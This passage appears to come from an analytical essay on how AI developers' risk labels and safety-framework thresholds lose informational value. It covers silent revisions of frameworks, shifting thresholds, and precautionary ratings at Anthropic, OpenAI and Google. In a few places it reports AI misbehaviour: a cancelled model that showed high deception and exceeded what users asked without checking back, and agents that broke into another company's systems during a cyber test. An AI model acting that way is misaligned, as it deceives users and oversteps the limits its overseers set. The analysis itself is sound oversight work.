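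Definitions would settle such questions, but Anthropic has explained why it doesn't attach numbers to its labels. In the pilot, it wrote that it didn't understand the pathways to harm well enough to reach a consensus on a precise probability. In August it again reported no consensus on a specific likelihood, this time for automated research. Zvi, who read the August report, didn't think "very low", "low" or "medium" had a strict definition, and called the conclusion "kind of vibey".

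The lack of consensus is a good reason not to publish a precise estimate, but defining a scale requires less agreement. Colleagues who disagree about whether a risk is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 could still agree that "very low" means less than one in 100. Under the framework, each Risk Report should include "an assessment of the overall level of risk", but without numerical limits for each label, readers can compare that level only with those in Anthropic's earlier reports.

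### Is a rating with two steps informative?

The August change is the main evidence in the rating's favor. Anthropic thought it had arguments for "very low", some senior staff apparently wanted to keep it, and dropping it predictably led to headlines about rising risk. If Anthropic had treated "very low" as a fixed phrase, it would have kept it. Revising the February weapons rating was even less convenient, because it drew attention to an 11-month failure that outsiders hadn't discovered.

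But readers learned more from the change in the rating than from the rating itself. In August they learned that Anthropic trusted its safety case less than it had in April. Someone who first looked in November and saw "low" would have learned only that Anthropic didn't consider the risk high, which they could have guessed because it was still selling the models.

The upward moves also made the one-word ratings less useful for telling the threats apart. In February, Anthropic rated novel weapons "low" and the other three threats some form of "very low". The June and September system cards together rate all four "low". If we treat the four threats like the 100 employees in the invented example, the word alone could provide at most 0.81 bits of information about their differences in February, and now provides none. The qualifiers still distinguish them a little, since only novel weapons have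 "significant uncertainty".

This is compression, though for a different reason than in German references. Employers inflated the grades of average workers, whereas Anthropic moved three risks up to a less flattering grade, probably with good reason. The remedy is also simpler, because Anthropic's scale has at least one word above "low", which Anthropic had not yet used for any of these threats.

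## Have the definitions behind the labels stayed fixed?

Most capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's High, have a written definition, though Anthropic hasn't published definitions of "low" and "very low". The company that wrote a definition can change it. No German employer can redefine the satisfaction scale, and the Bundesarbeitsgericht refused to move the starting grade from a 3 to a 2 even after most references had become "good" or better. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, and the company's own board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

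Readers can allow for a rewritten definition only if they know about it.

### How many changes do developers announce?

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much of this rewriting developers disclose. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, including files that a developer had replaced without changing the version number. Seven developers had published at least two numbered versions. Across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, Zhu traced 710 commitments, meaning statements of what the developer will do, intends to do or may do.

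Zhu called a change material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose or what follows from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of each change. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes.

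| Did the developer announce the change? | Example | Material changes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Meta changed its rule for "high" risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and listed this in its changelog | 140 |
| Partly | Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to at least every twelve, but wrote only that it was "adjusting" the schedule | 134 |
| No | OpenAI reduced a promise of continued access for outside researchers and governments to an optional clause, and mentioned this in none of its twelve changelog entries | 118 |

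The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account doesn't identify. On the strict reading, a partly announced change counts as silent:

(118 + 134) / 392 = 64%.

On the lenient reading, only the unannounced changes count:

118 / 392 = 30%.

The lenient rate is more relevant to someone who only needs a hint about where to look, and the strict rate to someone who wants to know what happened to a particular promise. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the lenient rate to 49% and the strict rate to 20%.

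Zhu left out five revisions for which Anthropic had published a redline, a copy of the text with every change marked. Zhu traced one of them as a check and found only five material changes. If the other four were equally small, including all five revisions would lower the strict rate from 64% to about 60%.

#### Are developers quieter about weaker promises?

Developers materially changed 306 existing commitments, and 230 of those changes (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If every addition counted as a strengthening, that share would fall to 48%. This would be generous to the developers, since a new commitment can be as loose as "may consider".

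On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So developers were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but they were more likely to describe a weakening vaguely. Google is an extreme case, having clearly announced 11 of 17 strengthenings and none of 23 weakenings across two revisions. In Anthropic's first major revision, by contrast, strengthenings were more often silent than weakenings.

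Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments. This would explain why changelogs omit many changes, but not why they describe weakened commitments more vaguely. A plausible reason for the vagueness is that companies like to talk about what they have added.

#### How reliable are these figures?

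Zhu was the only human who classified the changes. Claude models did most of the first round and all of the reliability checks, and Zhu, who had written the rules and knew the hypothesis, settled the disputes. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. When two other Claude models classified a sample, their agreement with Zhu on how clearly developers had announced changes was about 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

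The lenient rate is particularly sensitive to these judgments. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, because Zhu reclassified many changes from "not announced" to "partly announced". The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. There is also no comparison with other industries, so 64% may be normal for documents that companies write about themselves.

Most of the 710 commitments aren't definitions of labels, either. They cover things like security, governance and what the company will publish. Only 69 of the material changes concerned triggers and thresholds, the category closest to a changed criterion. Where developers had published an account, 60% of these changes counted as silent under the strict reading and 18% under the lenient one. So these developers usually told readers that something about their thresholds had changed, but often didn't say what.

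### Three rewritten frameworks

#### Google's missing number

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google's first threshold for AI research covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Google said it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0, published in September 2025. It deleted "can or", "e.g. 2x" and the dates, so the threshold covered a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially "from historical rates".

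Losing "can or" may matter more than losing the number, because "e.g." made the doubling only an example. Under the old wording, a model could reach the threshold because of what it was able to do, so the label could serve as a warning. The new wording, read literally, requires that somebody has already used the model to speed up AI progress.

Other developers have dropped numerical thresholds too. In June 2026, xAI replaced its limit on dishonest answers in the MASK test with a judgment about whether each risk is acceptable. Anthropic used to require a full assessment when a model was notably more capable, which it defined as at least four times the "effective compute" (a measure of training scale that also counts improvements in algorithms). Version 3.0 of its framework has no such trigger, though Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

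#### OpenAI's two remaining levels

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each field. The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical. Neither a low nor a medium grade had prevented a release, so OpenAI's decisions may not have changed much. But readers can no longer tell which models would have been graded low and which medium. Brokers removed distinctions in a similar way when they cut their scales from five ratings to three.

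The new version also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The definition of High stays the same, but readers can't infer the same things from the label, because the protections behind it now depend partly on what OpenAI's rivals do. According to Zhu, OpenAI listed the safeguards change in its changelog but left out a new footnote about modified models. Under the footnote, a model derived from one below the High threshold, for example by further training, will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

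#### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the framework "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place. Anthropic removed this language in version 3.0 (February 2026). It now promises to delay development only in certain situations, though it has since added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

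The old promise was weaker than it sounded because, as GovAI points out, a footnote had always allowed exceptions. At first these covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened them to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic had also softened the main text long before 2026. In version 1.0, it promised to pause whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to comply with its safety procedures. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the required safeguards were ready. Zhu counts this as an unannounced weakening, while Anthropic's changelog described the revision as "maintaining our commitment". In Anthropic's defence, the interim measures had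 to provide the same level of assurance as the missing safeguards, but outsiders can check a promise to pause much more easily.

Anthropic was open about the larger change in 2026, and its account of the revision ran to about 14,000 words. By Zhu's count, however, the account did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes, including 27 that it did not identify at all. For instance, Anthropic dropped, without saying so, its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

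### Did Anthropic retire its AI Safety Levels?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still uses the AI Safety Level names. It promises "ASL-3 protections" and has an appendix on the levels, and none of the five changes that Anthropic lists for this version concerns the names. Some reports that Anthropic retired the names in July 2026 are therefore wrong.

Anthropic had abandoned the ladder of future levels by February. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already contained the appendix, "Notes on ASLs". Earlier versions had required safeguards for more capable models to meet an ASL-4 standard, which GovAI notes Anthropic never clearly defined. The company now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to ask for a strong argument that a model is safe. It concedes that developers may disagree about what a good argument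 looks like.

The older change that limited "ASL" to safeguards dates from October 2024. Anthropic announced it under the heading "ASL definition changed", so it is one of the easier changes to notice.

#### A new name or a new test?

Moving a criterion changes what a label means but keeps its name, whereas a euphemism changes only the name. Meta made both kinds of change in a single file. In early 2025 it replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a slightly different text, also called version 1.1. It renamed "internal deployment" as "closed deployment", which Zhu considered only a change of terminology. But it also deleted the words "match or" from its description of the models that the framework covers, so the framework no longer covered a model that equalled the most capable ones without exceeding them.

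Once readers learn that "closed" means "internal", they lose no information. Deleting two words from a definition does more harm to the signal, because readers who know exactly what the old text meant will misinterpret the new one.

Some revisions change the name and the content together. Anthropic used to have thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In version 3.0 it removed the last two categories, and its current thresholds are called CB-1 and CB-2. The shorter name at least gives readers a clue that the scope has narrowed.

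The main labels show little sign of a euphemism treadmill, in which developers would replace alarming names with milder ones. OpenAI and Google have both kept the word "Critical". Developers have mostly changed the definitions and rules behind such words.

### A threshold that changed as models approached it

Verdicts can be hard to compare over time when the threshold behind them changes. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research went through four versions in less than a year and a half, according to GovAI and Anthropic's records.

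| Date | What a model had to do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic; a higher threshold required a dramatic acceleration of AI progress |
| February 24, 2026 | Compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
| April 2, 2026 | Double the rate of progress in AI capabilities overall, and not merely researchers' productivity |
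| July 8, 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or help double progress compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI |

Anthropic dropped its threshold for whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job two weeks after concluding, with hedges, that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it. Readers can no longer infer that a model can't do that job when Anthropic writes that it hasn't crossed the threshold for automated research.

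The timing looks suspicious, but if a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models, not pause. Anthropic's sabotage reports and Risk Reports cover much of the same ground. But GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer promises to make the specific argument that the old threshold would have required.

In the July revision, Anthropic settled a question that had come up in discussion. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without them, but Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold. It reasons that progress might continue at that pace, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the point where AI improves itself ever faster. This makes the threshold harder to cross than if only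 the effect of the tools counted, but also more exact than it was in February. Anthropic published a redline for this revision, as it had in April.

On May 26, two weeks before it released Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Zvi notes that the new definition depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He finds this reasonable as the main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to such a weapon. In September, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of this threshold. Readers can't tell from that conclusion whether the model would also have fallen short under the definition in force in February.

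### Why do developers revise their thresholds?

Anthropic said in February 2026 that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

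Detailed rules can also go out of date. In 2024, Anthropic dropped a requirement to test models with a safety margin of six times their current scale, because researchers couldn't yet reliably predict how much more dangerous a larger model would be. In the same revision, it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic had finished its latest assessment three days late and argued that the shorter interval led to rushed testing. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but it also makes a missed deadline less likely.

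Some requirements may be impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that no developer could currently protect its models against the most capable state hackers and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but chose not to because that would have undermined the policy's purpose.

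GovAI adds that if crossing a threshold obliges a company to pause, the company has a strong motive to decide that its model hasn't crossed it. With a milder obligation, the company has less to lose by giving an honest verdict. In the cheap-talk models, a writer whose interests are closer to the reader's can credibly convey more. Removing the pause could therefore, in theory, make Anthropic's threshold verdicts more informative, even though crossing a threshold now commits the company to less.

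GovAI's researchers at first disliked version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They thought that leaving the promise to pause in place and relying on the exception in the footnote would have given the company a reason to play down how much its own models added to the danger. They preferred an openly weaker policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep, though they worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

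These are good reasons to revise a threshold, but they don't help a reader compare two models. Suppose a developer calls a model High if it scores at least 70 on a test. One model scores 60. Its successor scores 75, but the developer raises the threshold to 80 before releasing it, so neither model is High. A reader who missed the change will think the second model scored below 70, when the label now shows only that it scored below 80. A reader who expects the developer always to keep the threshold above its latest model's score learns nothing from the label, however precise the definition is.

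Announcing a revision therefore solves only part of the problem. Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to its safety goals. On May 5, 2026, it recorded there that it had postponed the first phase of some ambitious security research from May 15 to September 30 because it wanted to use the resources for another goal. Readers can see what changed and why, but because the change came only ten days before the deadline, they have less reason to rely on the next one.

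Zvi expects companies to follow their own judgment when it conflicts with a threshold. He writes that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally, "in either direction". If he is right, "below the threshold" mostly means that the company doesn't consider the model dangerous enough to act on. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks they should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule that a model is about to trigger, and should be willing to make some real sacrifices to keep a rule they have come to consider foolish.

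## Do the labels still change what developers do?

If Zvi is right that companies mostly follow their own judgment, the labels may have little effect. One way to check is to look at what developers did after using them. A developer that has to add expensive safeguards whenever it calls a model "High" has a reason to use the word carefully, and outsiders can look for the safeguards. A German employer who writes "good" doesn't have to do anything afterward that would discourage careless use or that outsiders could check.

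An action that takes a lot of money or work doesn't prove that a label mattered, because the developer might have done the same thing without it. The last column of the table gives what the developer would most plausibly have done without the label in six cases.

| Date | Model and label | What the developer did | Main cost | Did the label cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4: ASL-3, as a precaution | Added filters and security controls | Computing power, some blocked legitimate requests | Largely |
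| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: alert threshold for cyber attacks | Planned more tests and faster work on safeguards | Staff time | Yes, but the action was small |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent: High in biology, as a precaution | Monitored all conversations for biological threats | Some blocked legitimate requests | Largely |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview: no label for the main danger | Withheld the model from general release | Lost sales | No |
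| August 2026 | Astra: "cannot rule out" Critical in cybersecurity | Paused some work and delayed the release | Several weeks | Partly |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra: concerns about behavior, not a capability level | Cancelled the release | A finished product | Not directly |

### Two precautionary labels in 2025

Anthropic decided to give Opus 4 stronger protections before it knew whether the model would need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was well below the threshold for helping people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. But it had improved on related tasks, so Anthropic chose to prepare the ASL-3 safeguards for its next top model. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had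 tested. When Anthropic released Opus 4 with the new safeguards, it still hadn't determined that the model crossed the threshold.

That sounds more like judgment than the effect of a label, but the framework required Anthropic to apply the higher standard to any model that it hadn't yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic also wrote in 2026 that it had developed its filters to comply with the ASL-3 standard.

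The best evidence that the tests mattered is that Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, which it released at the same time. Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly and didn't approach the threshold. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to look cautious, it could have given both models the label.

The safeguards were substantial. Separate language models read what users wrote and what Opus 4 answered, and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. These filters required a "moderate" amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that store the model, so that a thief would need a long time to copy it. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but in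 February 2026 it reported that it had kept improving them, at "reasonable costs". The protections were less complete than the announcement suggested, because the filters didn't run on the contractors' platforms until April 2026.

OpenAI's first High rating in biology, given to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, followed a similar pattern. ChatGPT agent can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the definition of High. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent got four right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions, it did no better than o3 and failed. Experts who tried the agent found that it could compress days of research into minutes, but also that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced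 person back by months.

OpenAI justified the label by saying that its models were already "on the cusp" of High. Each improvement might look minor, but several together could move a model past the threshold. Without such a rule, a company could release a series of slightly better models and never find one clearly different from the last.

Once OpenAI's internal safety advisers recommended treating the agent as High, the framework required safeguards. One program screened every conversation for biology, and a second, slower one checked whether the content was dangerous. In a deliberately difficult test, the second program caught 84% of the dangerous content, but about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI chose this balance and conceded that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses.

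OpenAI might have added some of these safeguards anyway. It had been working on them for more than a year, and it also guarded against the model helping experts, although the High threshold concerns only novices. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Still, the label made safeguards a condition for release rather than just a general intention.

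Outsiders disagreed about how much the rating proved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praised it in *Risky Business* as an example of precaution that other developers should copy. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* complained that OpenAI hadn't said whether it had put in place the security controls that a High rating requires. It added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. Users notice when a filter blocks their question, but they can't see how well a company protects its model from theft.

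Google's alert thresholds have had smaller consequences. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks in 2025, Google planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards, but it kept the model on the market. An alert doesn't commit Google to much, since the company may respond by adjusting the threshold.

### Mythos Preview and the missing label

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, although none of Anthropic's labels required this. It was the most restrictive action in the six cases that involved a working model and outside users. During testing, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair such flaws before attackers found them.

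In the system card, Anthropic wrote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The framework had thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for cyber attacks. Someone who relied on the summary would have learned that "catastrophic risks remain low", even though Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to sell to everyone.

In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi called it alarming that the framework hadn't picked up the danger, but was somewhat reassured that Anthropic withheld the model anyway. He had worried about the missing cyber category when Anthropic published version 3.0 of the framework on February 24, and found the omission stranger once he learned that the company had known about Mythos at the time. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview that same day.

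Another threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, arguably did apply, but Anthropic decided that it didn't. The threshold covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams. Anthropic acknowledged that on a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making such teams more productive. It asked instead whether Mythos Preview could provide something like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and concluded that it couldn't. This interpretation was sensible, since a search engine also makes scientists more productive. But Anthropic settled what the threshold meant while deciding whether its own model had crossed it. It expected to revise the wording, and did so in May.

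### Astra and its cancelled successor

OpenAI's framework did have a cyber threshold. In August 2026, within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, the company paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training, with programs that could alert security staff to interrupt risky activity.

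The label was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, attributed the company's growing concern to Astra's possible Critical rating and to an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved in the incident. OpenAI attributed a two-week pause in some of its most advanced training to the break-in. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28.

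OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released Astra two days later, so the highest label on its scale delayed the model but didn't stop it. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the gradual release with that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had been stricter than OpenAI even though it had no cyber label. This doesn't show that OpenAI was careless, because it had had several more months to develop safeguards and had evidence that they had improved. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyber attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High.

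On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Neither High nor Critical covers these problems, because the labels describe a model's capabilities rather than its behavior.

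Even so, the Critical label may have helped indirectly. When OpenAI applied it to Astra, the company explained that a model with such abilities could cause serious harm on its own if it ignored its instructions, and must therefore meet "a very high standard for alignment". Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected GPT-6.1 to be much better than Astra at working without human help. If GPT-6.1 was also at least as good at hacking, the same standard applied. Most likely, OpenAI's staff judged the model on its behavior, and the earlier label had made them stricter.

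The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI more than any of its labels had. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, so it gave up only an improvement to its product.

### Did "as a precaution" become routine?

Anthropic and OpenAI used cautious wording in at least six prominent verdicts between May 2025 and August 2026.

| Date | Model | Question | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
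| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Does it need ASL-3? | "could not rule out"; "precautionary measure" |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Is it High in biology? | no "definitive evidence"; "precautionary approach" |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (thinking version) | Is it High in biology? | no "definitive evidence"; "precautionary approach" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Can it automate AI research? | ruling it out is "becoming increasingly difficult" |
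| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Has it reached CB-1? | "hard to be confident" |
| August 2026 | Astra | Is it Critical in cybersecurity? | "cannot rule out" |

Three of these verdicts, all from 2025, contain the word "precautionary", and three contain a form of "rule out". Google also uses the latter phrase in one of its definitions. Six verdicts are too few to establish a trend in the wording, and a complete count would have to include every system card in which a developer confidently ruled out a danger.

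OpenAI's use of the phrase quickly became routine. Three weeks after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used almost the same sentence to explain why it was treating GPT-5's thinking version as High. Readers of the first system card learned from the second that the safeguards would continue, but little about whether GPT-5 was closer to the threshold.

Anthropic continued precautionary labelling after it stopped using the phrase. The company couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, the threshold for known kinds of weapons, and applied its filters "as with other models with these properties". Anthropic said that once it has the necessary safeguards, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer is "less load-bearing" for its estimate of the risk. It also planned to use "rule-in" and "rule-out" less in system cards. Precautionary labelling had become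 the default, so counting phrases alone might wrongly suggest that it had faded.

#### Do models with the label still get stronger safeguards?

The labels still changed what developers did in 2025. OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with o4-mini, a model it hadn't rated High in biology, on two sets of dangerous or borderline requests. The comparison tested only the models' training, without the monitoring programs.

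| Requests | Unsafe answers from o4-mini | Unsafe answers from ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written by biology experts trying to defeat the training | 22.1% | 12.1% |
| Selected to resemble risky requests from real users | 9.5% | 3.1% |

The newer model might have been safer even without the label, because training methods improve. The comparison between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 avoids this problem, since Anthropic released them together.

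In cybersecurity, OpenAI still had safeguards to add. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) announced the first general-purpose model with the corresponding safeguards in March. By August, High was no longer new, but Critical triggered further protections. In biology, the leading models of both companies now come with filters, so the label is less useful for telling them apart, though the filters still matter.

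### Compression at the grave end

Developers can compress their scale in the opposite direction from German employers, by giving serious labels to models that may not have crossed a threshold. Suppose that of 20 leading models, 5 have clearly crossed a threshold, 13 may have crossed it and 2 clearly haven't. If developers give the 13 uncertain models the same label as the 5 clear cases, 18 of the 20 will share it.

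| How the developer labels them | Models called "High" | Information in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| A separate label for each group | 5 | 1.24 bits |
| Uncertain models count as High | 18 | 0.47 bits |
| Uncertain models count as below High | 5 | 0.81 bits |

Under the precautionary rule, a reader who sees "High" raises her estimate of the chance that the model has clearly crossed the threshold by only three points, from 25% to 28%. She learns much more from the label's absence, because only the two models that the developer was able to clear go without it.

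The rule that requires proof preserves more information in this example, but it leaves 13 possibly dangerous models without extra safeguards. A developer may reasonably accept a less informative label in exchange for more safety, whereas German employers get no such benefit from courtesy grades.

Precaution also takes effort, which should limit how often developers use it, but much of the work comes at the start. Anthropic had to develop and test its filters for Opus 4, and could then adapt them for later models. As a severe label requires less new work, a developer has less reason to investigate whether a model deserves it.

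OpenAI's wording preserves some of the information that the labels have lost. It decided to "treat" ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High, which signals a precaution, but wrote in September 2026 that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold, which signals a finding. Readers who see only "High" or "Critical" in a headline miss this difference. Critical is also the highest level, so OpenAI will have no more serious label to use if most of its later models reach it.

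Precautionary labels have proved less useful for persuading others to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to show governments and competitors. In February 2026 it admitted that its uncertainty about whether models had crossed the thresholds made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. A company can protect its own model because it isn't sure, but competitors can cite the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

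### Did Anthropic publish its Mythos assessment too late?

A label can also lose its consequences if a developer doesn't do what its framework promises. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses Anthropic of this. Under version 3.0 of its framework, when the company "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model, it had to explain how the model changed its last Risk Report. It also had to do this within 30 days of determining that a model used internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

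Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, and the company published its assessment 42 days later, on April 7. By then, many of the companies that helped launch the model had been using it for several weeks. The April release also went only to selected organisations, yet in the system card Anthropic quoted the rule about public deployment as though it applied. According to the post, there is no principled reason to count that release as a public deployment but not the earlier access, so the assessment was late.

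The case that Anthropic missed the 30-day deadline is weaker. The period starts when Anthropic "determines" that a model poses such risks, and the framework set no deadline for making that determination. Anthropic would have been late only if it had reached that conclusion by about March 8. It rated the misalignment risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which leaves open whether the increase was "significant". On April 2, five days before the announcement, Anthropic changed the baseline for comparison from its public models to models covered by an earlier Risk Report.

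The main defence came from a commenter who doesn't work at Anthropic. He thought "public deployment" naturally means that the public can use the model, which they couldn't. The passage in the system card might have been left over from an earlier draft or from when Anthropic still planned a general release. Another commenter had lost patience with such defences and objected that Anthropic repeatedly implies a broad commitment, then retreats to a narrower reading when people hold it to the broad one.

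The complaint about early access seems stronger, mainly because of how Anthropic applied the rule in April. But the framework didn't define "public", so neither side can prove its case. An older promise caused a similar problem. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the model didn't need ASL-4 protections, although it had left that level largely undefined.

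The post says the delay made little difference to the risk of catastrophe. It treats the episode as a test of whether Anthropic can follow a checklist, reasoning that a company that gets easy decisions wrong will probably do worse with hard ones.

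## What could keep a safety vocabulary informative?

Defining words such as "public" and "very low" would help readers, but it wouldn't stop a developer from giving every model the same label or from changing the definition later.

### Tie the words to numbers

In March 1951, US intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent had meant about 65%, and the official had assumed much less. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the other members of the estimates board the same question. They had approved the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

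Kent and a colleague first tried to assign odds to 11 common phrases, but decided that the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. They then started with the numbers and settled on five levels: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). Each had a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points.

Some colleagues liked the chart, but others laughed at it, and Kent gave up seeking agreement on a fixed vocabulary. The confusion went beyond his board. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other phrases. According to a history published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in 1976 with printing percentages in two of its major product lines.

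The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, now requires a scale much like Kent's. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, divides likelihood into seven steps. For example, "unlikely" means 20–45%, "very unlikely" 5–20% and "almost no chance" 1–5%.

AI developers couldn't use this scale unchanged, because its lowest step starts at 1%. A 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe and a 1-in-a-million chance would both fall below it. A useful scale for such risks might give each word a tenfold range, so that "low" meant between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. It would also need a time period, since a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year adds up to almost 1 in 100 over a decade.

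ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in the basis for that judgment, and they may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Anthropic's rating combines the two. Separate labels would have made it easy to see that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026 mainly because it had become less confident. Doubt about a safety argument also raises the overall risk, so a developer could publish both the risk if its argument is sound and the risk after allowing for the chance that it isn't.

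People may not use a scale even when it is compulsory. A contributor to The Cipher Brief called ODNI's scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and thought analysts were "quite unlikely" to use it, by which the writer meant a chance of less than 30%, a range that doesn't match any step on the scale.

#### Do readers take in the numbers?

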